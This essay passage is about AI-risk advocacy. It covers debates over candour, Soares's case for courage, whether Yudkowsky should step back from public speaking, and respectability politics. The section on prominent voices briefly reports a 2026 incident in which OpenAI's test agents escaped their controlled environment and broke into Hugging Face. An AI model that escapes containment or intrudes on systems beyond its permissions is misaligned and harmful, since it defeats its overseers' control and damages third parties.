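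Another commenter, whom others call Alex, complained that Daniel had attacked the framing and ignored the substance. Alex thought that forum members often criticise an argument's style to dismiss unpopular views. Daniel answered that he was objecting to rhetorical tricks that make it harder for people to find the truth, and that he would not have replied if the post had made its case in another way. A third commenter, Nick, agreed with Daniel because the tricks were a large part of the argument. Daniel's answer was reasonable, since the post's main claim was an accusation of lying and he was entitled to dispute that word.

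One of the pair returned to the subject in *on lies and liars*, where he said that some of the feedback had disappointed him. Several people had argued that a lie of omission can't be a lie because it needs the qualifier "of omission". One had pointed out that a witness swears to tell the truth and, separately, the whole truth. The oath does treat these as different duties, but it includes both because a witness who leaves things out can mislead a jury as badly as one who lies.

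OliviaJ was a more sympathetic critic. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published dialogue about honesty in policy work, she agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs spoil the information everyone else relies on and make it harder for others to be honest. But she thought the talk of lying and cowardice was wrong. She said she used to have a very similar rant of her own, but had become more sympathetic to people who work with government since moving to Washington. Washington may have changed her in just the way Leahy and Gabe warn about, but it is at least as likely that she learned something there about why people choose their words carefully.

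### Soares on shame and courage

Leahy and Gabe were mainly concerned with what silence does to allies. Soares, one of the two people they praise for candour, wrote about its effect on listeners in June 2025, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). He says that people are very good at picking up social cues. Listeners will tend to treat the belief that AI will kill us all as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. He adds that there is no need to sound fringe when Nobel laureates, the heads of AI laboratories and the most cited researchers in the field say there is a real problem.

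His main anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official. Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but they softened their message, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until they became superintelligent and wiped humanity out, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

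Soares concludes that people in the movement, especially those in policy, are being "far too cowardly". He also relies on endorsements of the book he was about to publish with Yudkowsky. He and his critics disagree about what the failure of SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, shows. The dinner is weak evidence, because Soares says he isn't free to share all the details of such meetings, and people have told him that officials are probably just saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

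*Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a web page that accompanies the book, gives four reasons for not hiding a fear of extinction behind safer topics such as job losses or deepfakes. The first is that the speaker is likely to get caught. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that someone who campaigns on an issue they privately think secondary will make arguments that don't quite add up, and listeners will decide that the speaker is either confused or dishonest. Second, they think hiding the fear is probably unnecessary, because frank conversations with officials have gone well. Third, a law against deepfakes would do little about superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be time to introduce people to the subject over many years. They add that they have no expertise in politics.

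In the comments on his essay, Soares gave examples of what he means by courage. A speaker might say that the race towards superintelligence is "ridiculously risky" and that humanity shouldn't be running it, or tell a listener, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Soares thinks even someone who is building superintelligence can speak courageously, by saying openly that nobody should be allowed to, that ideally every AI company would shut down, and that they are only doing it because they expect to do it better than the next person. He thinks the statement isn't cowardly, though the person's conduct may be a bit cowardly.

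His examples of cowardice sound more reasonable. One speaker says we can all agree that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. Another says that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention because the consequences would be huge. A third says that AI companies put civilisation at risk in some unlikely but extreme cases and should be responsible for managing those risks. All three privately think the danger from superintelligence is pressing or substantial. But someone who thought bioweapons were the main danger could say the first sentence honestly. So nobody can tell whether a sentence is cowardly without knowing what the speaker believes, and allies who make the accusation are often guessing.

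Courage in this sense doesn't require rudeness. In a footnote, Soares describes how someone might tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, state plainly what the evidence seems to show, offer to discuss the reasons at any time, and suggest working together meanwhile where their interests overlap. In a note in MIRI's copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares says that cowardice concerns "the content, not the tone or demeanor", and accepts that a speaker who seems arrogant or overconfident can annoy people and cause a backlash.

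Soares's position concedes a good deal to people who want message discipline. He doesn't oppose asking Yudkowsky to be less abrasive, as long as the critic is happy for Yudkowsky to keep saying that everyone will die. He would object if a speaker responded to such a request by changing the subject to bioweapons. Soares also gives advice about how to sound when he tells people to speak without shame.

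### What is obvious to the listener

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed in the comments that it's good not to seem ashamed. But he thought it would often be a mistake to follow Soares's original advice to share concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible". Listeners are more comfortable with a speaker who understands where they are starting from. If the speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots or is an ideologue, and they find it harder to ask why anyone would believe the claim.

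Shlegeris recommends stating the concern plainly while making clear which parts are easier to accept. For instance, he tries to convey that "AI is a huge deal" is simpler than the claim that an AI might want to take our stuff. He learned this partly by getting it wrong in a talk. He had hoped the audience would push back, but someone wrote a blog post criticising him for acting as if weird beliefs were obvious.

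Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to condescend, or to pretend that something was obvious if they didn't think so. The essay now includes advice to remember how straightforward, sensible and widely supported the key elements of one's concerns are. Another commenter, who disagrees with Soares about a lot, also supported him on shame, arguing that a person who doesn't believe that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone can still say without embarrassment that the threat is real and that society should be doing more about it. The commenter advised people to work out which position they can state with courage and state it.

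### Why advocates sound timid

Soares said so many of his allies sound unsure because they spend a lot of time arguing with one another over whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 25% or 90%. When an official asks how bad things look, they answer as if they were still having that argument, and forget to mention their confident belief that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they're doing.

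Shlegeris doubted that this was a big effect, and said he didn't know anyone who spoke to elected officials without conviction for that kind of reason. He guessed that people express uncertainty mainly because they worry that their position is unpalatable. He thought a bigger obstacle to persuading anyone that the situation is crazy is that so many AI safety people work for AI companies.

Shlegeris's explanation is closer to preference falsification than Soares's, because Shlegeris thinks people hide a belief to avoid a bad reaction. But the reaction they fear would come from officials, not allies. If that is the main cause, most advocates would sound just as timid even if allies stopped criticising one another. Soares also suspects that people mistake their own discomfort at saying something radical for evidence that it would be received badly, which could happen even to someone no ally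 had ever criticised.

Some people also stay quiet simply because they disagree. A commenter who described the view from "the 25% perspective" said he couldn't honestly declare that the race should stop without being more specific, because the people demanding a stop might make many possible futures much worse. He compared them loosely to the Iranian leftists who argued that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and had to end. They had a point, but a great deal depended on how the regime ended.

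Someone replied to one commenter that people with views like his often wish AI development would stop but end up telling outsiders only that stopping is a naive strategy. The commenter agreed that this was an easy mistake and said he had sometimes made it. He was now trying to say more consistently that he wished people wouldn't develop AI. His doubts about the strategy were sincere, but outsiders who heard only those doubts didn't learn that he also wanted development to stop.

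*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, a Redwood Research essay, puts even more weight on disagreement. Its author works with AI companies on modest safety measures rather than campaigning for radical ones. The author attributes this partly to specialisation, and most of the rest to real disagreement with the campaigners about the risks and about which measures are promising. If that is typical of moderates, Leahy and Gabe have mistaken many people who disagree with them for people who agree and won't say so.

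### Testimony of self-censorship

If pressure from allies silences people, some of them should be able to describe it, at least afterwards, but very few have. The clearest account comes from one of the LessWrong curators, who choose posts for the site to feature. On selecting Soares's essay, the curator admitted to having been "at times more cautious" in expressing views than they now wished. The curator said that prevailing messages of caution had contributed significantly, and that they would have liked to read something like the essay before deciding how careful to be. The curator also found the essay's argument "only moderately convincing", which makes the admission more credible.

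Even this testimony supports only part of the objection. Allies do send messages of caution, but the curator doesn't mention seeing anyone criticise a spokesperson, or fearing any particular penalty. Another reader thanked Soares for helping them find the courage to talk about AI risk. They had held back because they thought they had to understand everything about the subject before they could say they were deeply worried. Either pressure over credentials or ordinary modesty might encourage that belief.

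People outside the movement's quarrels also describe holding back what they believe. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he first defended openly released AI models because he feared that a few companies would gain too much power. He said he had talked more about innovation in public because he wanted to make arguments that made sense to people at the time. The philosopher William MacAskill said on the same podcast that publishers had influenced the content of his first book on effective altruism and hadn't wanted it to be too weird. Neither man mentioned allies objecting to his tone.

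Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, made a broader charge in a 2026 exchange about effective altruists' influence on AI. He said people in and around Open Philanthropy had contributed to "a culture of caginess, soft-pedaling". He thinks such self-censorship makes it harder for governments and AI companies to understand their situation.

Bensinger judges candour by what the public usually hears. Dario Amodei, for instance, has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but Bensinger points out that he said so on stage when someone asked him for a number, and that Anthropic has never put such a warning on its front page. This is a better test than whether a person has ever said something frightening. It also fits the original complaint by Leahy and Gabe, who accused people of making other beliefs more prominent than their wish for a halt.

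But Shlegeris, who knows many of the people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, said in the same exchange that he had never felt any pressure from them to play down his concerns. He also thought Amodei's public statements about the danger were reasonably honest, because Amodei really does consider an AI takeover unlikely. Bensinger has since apologised for sounding as if he were criticising everyone who worked at Open Philanthropy.

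The shortage of testimony doesn't prove much, because people who have silenced themselves are unlikely to announce it. An anonymous survey could provide better evidence by asking people who work on AI safety whether they want a halt, whether they have said so publicly, and whose reaction they feared. Leahy and Gabe don't cite such a survey, and neither does Soares. Without one, it is reasonable to believe that some people in the movement say less than they think, but much less certain that criticism from allies is the main reason.

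### Pressure on moderates

Leahy and Gabe apply a lot of pressure themselves, and it counts as policing in the objectors' own sense of the word. They accuse unnamed colleagues of lying for personal gain and call Christiano's silence "the loudest". They ask readers who know someone who privately favours a halt to tell that person to say so "unequivocally". If some of these acquaintances turn out to want to keep racing, they suggest that readers "might want to stop finding excuses for them".

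It could also have a chilling effect. A researcher might think, on the merits, that responsible scaling policies are better than a halt, but have friends who mostly admire Leahy and Gabe, whom she has seen treat defenders of these policies as liars or as accomplices in a race to destroy the world. She may keep her opinion to herself, or express more enthusiasm for a halt than she feels. Granovetter's arithmetic applies equally to her belief, and the movement could overestimate its support for stopping.

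Soares is milder. He uses unnamed friends who worked on SB 1047 as his example and reports their side of the argument, but he still calls many colleagues cowardly. One commenter on his essay asked for the courage to "morally stigmatize" people who work in the AGI industry. Stigma is meant to make a position harder to hold in public, and some of the people it would target belong to the AI risk movement.

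Leahy and Gabe can answer that they are asking people to say more, and that someone who sincerely opposes a halt can comply by saying so. A critic who wants Yudkowsky off the air would be satisfied only by his silence, so their demand is easier to defend than a call to withdraw. But it protects moderates only if they can say they oppose a halt without being punished for it. Leahy and Gabe make that harder when they tell readers to stop excusing people who say so. If they dropped the accusation of lying and asked colleagues what they believe, they would probably hear more honest answers.

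## The objection that nobody takes the withdrawn speaker's place

People who ask Yudkowsky to stop appearing in public tend to picture someone calmer doing the interview instead. Objectors reply that the interview may not happen without him. They think critics should compare a speaker with whoever would actually replace them, if anyone.

### Yudkowsky's search for a successor

Well before podcasts brought him a large audience, Yudkowsky was complaining that he had no successor. In 2022 he posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which sets out in 43 numbered points why he expects superintelligence to kill everyone and why nobody is close to preventing it. He wrote that he had been busy with other things for about five years and nobody else had produced such a list in that time. He said he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, "and yet here I am writing this".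 He thought a world that was going to survive wouldn't leave the job of pointing out lethal problems to "one tired guy with health problems".

He was talking about researchers, though, and his standard was very high. To count as his peer, a person would have to be able to write the list from scratch, unprompted. Someone who learned the arguments from Yudkowsky and explains them well would fail that test, but could still be an excellent podcast guest. Some people may also not have written such a list because they disagreed with its claims. One commenter replied that many of them were speculation about a technology nobody had seen, and that his own guesses were much more hopeful.

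In the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky told Dwarkesh Patel how he had tried to replace himself. He had written the Sequences, the essays on clear thinking around which LessWrong formed, mainly as an instruction manual for younger versions of himself. He thought there must be about ten such people who needed only a few hints, some of them smarter than he was, but he said they "are not really here". He had also mentored one person for a year, without success. He said he might retire if four people could each do 99% of what he did, but then decided he probably wouldn't, because a fifth would still add a lot.

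*Catching the Eye of Sauron* calls this a strange way to look for successors and offers a guess that fewer than 100 people with the necessary ability had ever read the Sequences. If that guess is roughly right, Yudkowsky's failure is better evidence about his method than about how many successors he could have found.

The commenter on that post who wanted Yudkowsky to improve or step aside had a more practical worry about whether Yudkowsky could pass his interview requests on to anyone else.

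### When withdrawing pays

Suppose a podcast invites a speaker whose appearance would do the movement 2 units of good. A better speaker would do 5 units, and an empty slot would do none. If the first speaker declines and the better one has a chance *p* of getting the slot, declining does 5*p* units of good on average. That is more than 2 only if *p* is above 40%. If *p* is 20%, declining does 1 unit of good, half as much as accepting.

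If the first speaker's appearance would do slight harm (−1), declining is the right choice even if nobody else appears. So the two sides need to settle whether the speaker's appearances do any good and how likely a better speaker is to get the slot.

Many of Yudkowsky's critics, including the 2023 commenter, think his appearances do harm, and *Please be serious* makes the same claim. If they are right, he should stop whether or not anyone replaces him. The objection that nobody would take his place works only against critics who think that he does some good and that somebody else would do more.

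Leaving the slot empty may also be worth less than 0, because an opponent may fill it. Transformer says that the movement created a vacuum by working in private, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling it. Withdrawal is better when *p*, the probability that the better speaker takes the slot, is greater than (*a* − *e*)/(*b* − *e*), where *a* is the value of the original speaker's appearance, *b* is the value of the better speaker's, and *e* is the value of the slot if the better speaker doesn't take it. The table shows how much the answer depends on the scores.

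| Speaker appears | Better speaker appears | Neither appears | Withdrawal pays if the chance of a better speaker is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | above 40% |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | above 80% |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | above 50% |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | anything, even zero |
| −1 | 5 | −2 | above 14% |

In the last row, the speaker does harm but should still accept unless there is a reasonable chance of a replacement, because an opponent speaking instead would do more harm.

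A speaker can also suggest someone better to the host, and do the interview if the host says no. With the original scores and a 20% chance that the host agrees, this is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.6, compared with 2 for accepting outright and much less for withdrawing. As long as the speaker does some good and asking does no harm, suggesting a substitute is never worse than accepting outright or withdrawing. A reader who disliked the Lex Fridman interview made a similar proposal, that Yudkowsky use whatever influence he had with Fridman to get a better speaker onto a later episode. The replacement argument gives Yudkowsky a good reason not to simply withdraw, but no reason to refuse that request.

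The chance of a replacement also depends on whether the invitation is for a specific person. The $10,000 offer on *Doom Debates!* was for a debate with Yudkowsky, and would probably have lapsed if he had refused. But a news producer who needs someone to explain extinction risk by six o'clock will call the next person on the list.

### The alternatives critics proposed

Critics did have particular people in mind. The reader who gave the Fridman interview four out of ten expected that Connor Leahy, Michaël Trazzi or the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles would have prepared properly and scored at least eight. Another had admired Leahy on a machine learning podcast, called him smart, funny and charming, and wanted to send "a council of charming doomers" to the media. A third thought Miles's videos were the most accessible explanation of the risk.

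The first reader also suggested Paul Christiano. But Christiano was the colleague whose silence Leahy and Gabe complained about that October, and Leahy's accusations of lying might not have suited people who wanted a gentler messenger. Naming an alternative is much easier than finding one who is willing, whom hosts will invite, and whom the other critics will like.

By 2026 there was an obvious candidate to take Yudkowsky's place. *Please be serious* proposed Nate Soares, who knows Yudkowsky's arguments and is, in its view, "a tad bit more charismatic". Soares was clearly willing. According to Transformer, he had toured with the book he wrote with Yudkowsky and spoken at the March protest in San Francisco, and in February the two of them had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. But because Soares was already touring, he couldn't take on all of Yudkowsky's invitations as well as his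 own.

A commenter who defended Yudkowsky said the argument is tricky to explain and that nobody else was doing "a clearly better job". The commenter guessed that a poll would put Yudkowsky in the top tenth of the population for public speaking and above the median LessWrong participant, and was willing to bet on it. But winning that bet wouldn't settle much, because a host looking for a guest would be comparing Yudkowsky with someone like Soares or Miles rather than with the median LessWrong participant.

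### Crowding out, and training

Yudkowsky could be partly responsible for the shortage of speakers. Hosts invite people they have heard of, and someone who might have become a spokesperson may decide that the movement already has one. Yudkowsky raised this possibility when talking to Patel. He said that another Yudkowsky wouldn't have stopped him, but he conceded that if he had never lived, somebody else might have filled the role.

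If the speaker is crowding out other speakers, turning down one interview is a poor test of what would happen if he withdrew for good. Nobody else may be ready to do that interview. But if he were absent for two years, hosts would have to find other guests, and some of those guests would become well known. Withdrawing could therefore do harm at first and still help later, although anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years has less reason to wait.

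There is also evidence that Yudkowsky brings speakers in. John Sherman worked in television and video production and knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. He now runs two organisations that warn about AI. This is only one case, and people who were put off because the role seemed taken would be much harder to find, since they never became spokespeople.

Training could make the question less urgent. Akshyae Singh founded the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. He thinks the dangers aren't hard to grasp and that he could explain them to his parents. He blames people in the field who treat talking to non-experts as a nuisance. Training people to explain the problem is more achievable than Yudkowsky's aim of finding people who could have discovered it.

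One of the fellows was Trazzi, whom the LessWrong reader had already recommended in 2023. A programme that improves existing speakers is useful, but it adds fewer new speakers than it has fellows. A good TikTok presenter may also be no help when a senator wants to question an expert for an hour.

Another approach, which doesn't require anyone to give up an interview, is to work with people who already have an audience. The founder of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says it has worked with nine French YouTubers and that one video reached more than 3.5 million views in a month.

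### The growth in prominent voices

The public would now keep hearing about the danger if Yudkowsky went quiet, whatever was true in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that year to speak freely about the risks, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. On 16 September 2026 he spoke at a private briefing that Bernie Sanders had arranged for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

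When reporters asked Hinton how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He said AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people did something.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Two months later, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies, including his own, must slow down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. It says safety concerns had already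 gone mainstream after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and tweeted.

All these people spoke up while Yudkowsky was still making appearances, so he can't have been keeping everyone else away. But they might have spoken up without him too. Amodei's reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both would have worried him even if Yudkowsky had retired in 2023.

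### Whether they say the same thing

Most of the new speakers ask for less than the halt that MIRI wants. The employees who signed the July letter asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development, in case anyone wants to use them, but they didn't ask for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), though he would have been more explicit about existential risk. He thinks its writers made the letter easier to sign by not spelling out the full threat and by talking about "pacing" rather than a pause or a shutdown.

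Amodei does want a slowdown, but not a halt. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), lists his proposals: independent evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, he says the risk depends on how people build AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

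In the second essay, Amodei also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. MIRI strongly disagrees. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the claim in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and also disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

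The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow down to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. He changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), after Amodei offered, as an experiment and a first small step, to have Anthropic wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones.

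So a host who replaced Yudkowsky with Amodei would get a more conventional guest, who would tell the audience that MIRI's main demand was a mistake. In the invented example, the better speaker's appearance was worth 5, but that score depends on what you want the audience to hear. Anton Leicht might give Amodei a 5 and consider him an obvious replacement, but MIRI might give him less than 0 and not consider him a replacement at all.

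Hinton is closer to MIRI, since he says that "we need to slow down" and that AI may escape human control. But he has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, far below Yudkowsky's 99%.

Other people now ask for a stop. Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* (2026) reports that Sanders has proposed laws that would ban superintelligence and suspend advanced AI development until there are safety rules. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. That autumn the blogger Scott Alexander complained that too many people were telling AI companies to stop regardless of what their rivals did. He supports a global pause but fears these demands will weaken the companies' safety efforts, which the world will need if there is no such pause. Mowshowitz sets out that argument and rejects much of it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA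 Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could pause alone, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody followed.

The call for a halt no longer depends on Yudkowsky, but his belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone still has few prominent advocates. Irving would let a company resume training if its rivals carried on, and Lifland would have the United States resume, as slowly as it safely could, if China refused a deal. Those fallback plans make sense to people who think humanity has a fair chance of surviving superintelligence, but very little sense to someone who thinks that whoever builds it will kill everyone, including themselves. Soares can make that case, and *Please be serious* suggested him as the replacement. But if Yudkowsky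 withdrew, much of the work of explaining the most pessimistic view would fall to one person, which is the situation Yudkowsky complained about in 2022.

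## The objection from respectability politics

Soares and Yudkowsky make the same argument, so a critic who prefers Soares mostly prefers his manner. Some objectors think the AI risk movement shouldn't choose its speakers by manner. They dislike the idea that a warning about human extinction has to come from someone who dresses like a lawyer, and they doubt that people would listen more to a man in a suit. People who study other movements call such demands on speakers respectability politics.

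### Black Baptist women and their successors

The historian Evelyn Brooks Higginbotham introduced the phrase "politics of respectability" in *Righteous Discontent*, her 1993 study of women in the Black Baptist church between 1880 and 1920. These women urged other Black Americans to be clean, sober, thrifty, polite and sexually restrained. They valued such conduct for its own sake and also hoped it would refute the stereotypes that white Americans used to justify segregation. The same women condemned lynching and demanded equal treatment, so Higginbotham didn't treat their strategy as simple submission. But she saw that it encouraged reformers to blame poorer Black people's behaviour for the way whites treated them.

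Later writers mostly use the phrase as a criticism. They say that a group using this strategy concedes that the powerful may ignore anyone who doesn't conform, and that the concession rarely works because people who despise a group will find another reason to despise it.

The gay rights movement has had this quarrel for 70 years. The Daughters of Bilitis, a lesbian organisation founded in 1955, decided in its first months that "if slacks are worn they must be women's slacks". *The Women of Color Behind the Daughters of Bilitis* suggests that the rule probably convinced some working-class women in the gay bars that the group wasn't for them. According to *There was something grotesque*, a thesis on the organisation, its leaders kept up a respectable public image because they hoped for long-term change. In 1973 the activist Sylvia Rivera told a gay rights rally in New York that its members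 belonged to "a white middle-class club". Good Faith Media's *The False Gospel of Respectability Politics* quotes her speech with approval. Harvey (2021) complains in *Pride Parades and Respectability Politics* that the community still has the same circular argument every June about what people should wear to the parade.

A little experimental evidence suggests that respectability fails to win people over. In 2021, Philip Edward Jones published a paper on whether straight Americans become more supportive when campaigners present gay people as living by conventional norms. According to a reader's summary collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online discussion of research, this did not reduce hostility in his survey experiments. But a survey experiment measures the reaction to a short message, whereas the Daughters of Bilitis hoped to change minds over decades.

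Choosing a public face carefully also seems to have helped the civil rights movement. In March 1955 police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Claudette Colvin, who was 15, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Local leaders decided not to build a campaign around her. Nine months later they built the bus boycott around Rosa Parks, an older woman with a job and a reputation that was hard to attack. Colvin still helped the movement as a plaintiff in the court case that ended segregation on the city's buses.

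### Where the comparison with AI advocates is weak

AI advocates are in a very different position from these people. White Americans dismissed Black Baptist women for being Black, which good conduct couldn't change. People dismiss AI advocates for a strange belief, and many of the advocates are well educated and have rich donors and access to senators. Comparing criticism of Yudkowsky's hat to segregation will sound absurd, and probably offensive.

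The charge of conceding too much is also weaker here. Black Americans were entitled to equal treatment however they behaved, so a strategy that made their rights look conditional on good behaviour conceded something false and important. Nobody has a comparable right to be believed about superintelligence. A legislator who receives far more warnings than she can investigate wrongs nobody by using rough cues to choose among them.

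It's still reasonable to worry about which cues she uses. She can learn almost nothing about whether AI is dangerous from a speaker's clothes, and a movement that promotes people for seeming sound may end up with leaders who are better at seeming sound than at being right. One LessWrong commenter thinks this has already happened in funding. In the commenter's view, Open Philanthropy gave grants for this kind of work only to people it didn't regard as public relations risks, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky would have qualified. The commenter presented this as an impression and cited no grant records.

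Gabriel Alfour, who accused his colleagues of lying in 2023, has since designed a campaign to brief politicians on extinction risk for the advocacy group ControlAI. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that most policy organisations worry about respectability because they think their problem is persuading people. He thinks the real problem is that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. If he is right, telling more people matters more than finding the ideal messenger. But the messenger may still affect whether people hearing about the danger for the first time choose to hear more.

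### The fedora

In the 2023 argument over Yudkowsky's hat, the commenter who defended it on LessWrong wrote that "we shouldn't be asking people to be less than themselves". The commenter said that fussing over appearances had nothing to do with seeking the truth and reminded them of cults and of a mother who won't let you go out dressed like that. They also objected, more practically, that the fedora's bad reputation mattered to some people on the internet but probably not to the average American, politician or AI researcher. And they thought nobody wins public attention by being adequate at conventional media, citing the Kardashians and the YouTuber MrBeast, who each succeeded by inventing a new form.

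The person who replied agreed that it would be good to live in a world where a fedora was just a hat, but said that preventing a catastrophe was a separate goal and "a tad bit more important". So their advice was to "lose your pride and ditch the fedora".

The hat's defender then conceded that clothes can sometimes do serious damage, and said they would disapprove if a well-known member of the community wore a Soviet flag on a podcast. They said the damage from a fedora depends on how bad the association is, multiplied by the number of viewers who make it. They also thought a disreputable image could help, and gave the example of Liquid Death, a canned water brand valued at $700 million, whose menacing name lets people drink water at rock concerts without embarrassment.

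By this point the critic had admitted that the stereotype was a "Very Online thing" and that most people probably didn't care, but they still thought it slightly safer to leave the hat at home, partly because it might attract viewers who like what fedoras stand for. They also pointed out that anyone who understands the media thinks about what to wear to an interview.

The two people began by disagreeing about authenticity but ended up agreeing that the hat hardly mattered. The defender had also guessed that Yudkowsky wore it to make a point, perhaps to reclaim it as a celebration of cleverness. Yudkowsky's own explanation was just that he liked it, so asking him would probably have settled the question.

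### The steampunk outfit

Yudkowsky's outfit for his 2026 debate with the anonymous "AI lab director" was much harder to overlook. He wore a steampunk costume, a science-fiction version of Victorian dress, with a hat and goggles. *Please be serious* said it looked like something from a comic convention and later compared it to a cartoon villain's clothes.

One reader strongly downvoted the post, saying that telling people how to dress, whom to talk to or how to live "always feels authoritarian to me". But the author had no authority over Yudkowsky and was asking only about his public appearances. The author wrote that if he dressed like that at home, it would seem a bit odd but wouldn't deserve a post.

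Another commenter, making a more careful case, accepted that ordinary clothes would slightly improve Yudkowsky's reputation and would have wanted him to wear them to meet the president. But they couldn't bring themselves to require public figures to give up harmless fun just to avoid public disapproval. For the same reason, they said, they wouldn't want a norm that made gay people hide their sexuality to gain public approval. They thought it would be sad to be over 40, tired, convinced that the world was about to end, and forbidden to wear cool clothes.

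The author laughed at the comparison, arguing that Yudkowsky had worn normal clothes before and that a taste in clothes is nowhere near as deep or fixed as a sexual orientation. The author is right that a norm about clothes would be a much lighter burden than a norm about sexuality. But the commenter's point was that public approval isn't enough to justify a norm, and the example of sexuality does show that. Once both sides accept that the burden on the person counts too, they have to weigh a small benefit to the movement against a small loss to Yudkowsky, and reasonable people could disagree about which matters more.

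The commenter who cited Richard Stallman and the free software movement said they had "no love for Yudkowsky" and conceded that he might be a worse advertisement for his cause than Stallman was for free software. But they thought the unusual people Yudkowsky attracts have been especially good at spreading his ideas. The author asked whether the movement really needed to appeal specially to steampunk enthusiasts.

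The history of free software is less reassuring than the commenter suggests. In 1998 some of its supporters began calling it "open source", largely to make it more attractive to businesses. Companies took it up, but the people promoting it under the new name emphasised its practical advantages and said much less about Stallman's moral claim that users should control their own software. He has complained about this ever since. Eccentric and conventional advocates can work side by side, as the commenter says, but the conventional ones may succeed with a different message, and MIRI could make the same complaint about Amodei.

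Another reader guessed that people are fed up with a professional elite trained to sell them nonsense convincingly, so a speaker who looks casual might do no harm. The reader had no proof but would have bet on it. The author asked whether the reader lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, and said that people in Florida, where the author came from, would accept casual clothes but be distracted by this outfit. The author had no data either. Even if audiences do distrust polish, that seems to support wearing ordinary casual clothes more than wearing goggles, since a costume takes as much planning as a suit.

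### What it costs to change clothes

People who want more discipline have a good answer to most of this. Spokespeople can easily change their clothes without saying anything false. Yudkowsky could wear a grey jacket and still tell an audience that everyone is going to die. He wouldn't be deceiving anyone about what sort of man he is, because viewers know that people dress up for television.

Someone could agree with Leahy, Alfour and Soares about candour and still ask him to leave the goggles at home.

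The answer works less well as a general rule about manner. Yudkowsky can take off a hat, but a speaker who stammers or finds eye contact difficult can't change that so easily. A dress code also affects people who never go on television. Each member of the Daughters of Bilitis could follow the rule about slacks with little effort, but a whole class of women may have taken it to mean that they weren't wanted. A request to one prominent man about one interview is much less likely to have that effect than a standard for the whole movement.

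If the clothes hardly matter, as both sides of the fedora argument came to think, that is another reason not to discuss them in public. A friend could make the same request privately and would be more likely to succeed.

### Credentials

Objectors think people who raise Yudkowsky's lack of schooling are avoiding his argument. He cannot get a degree quickly, so asking for a spokesperson with credentials means asking for someone else.

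One commenter made this objection in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of how far to trust Yudkowsky's judgement. The commenter believed Yudkowsky was wrong in two or three serious ways. But he had set out his arguments at length, so critics could refute them. Attacking his overall credibility instead felt to the commenter like "a severe epistemic transgression", and the commenter didn't want a community that accepted this.

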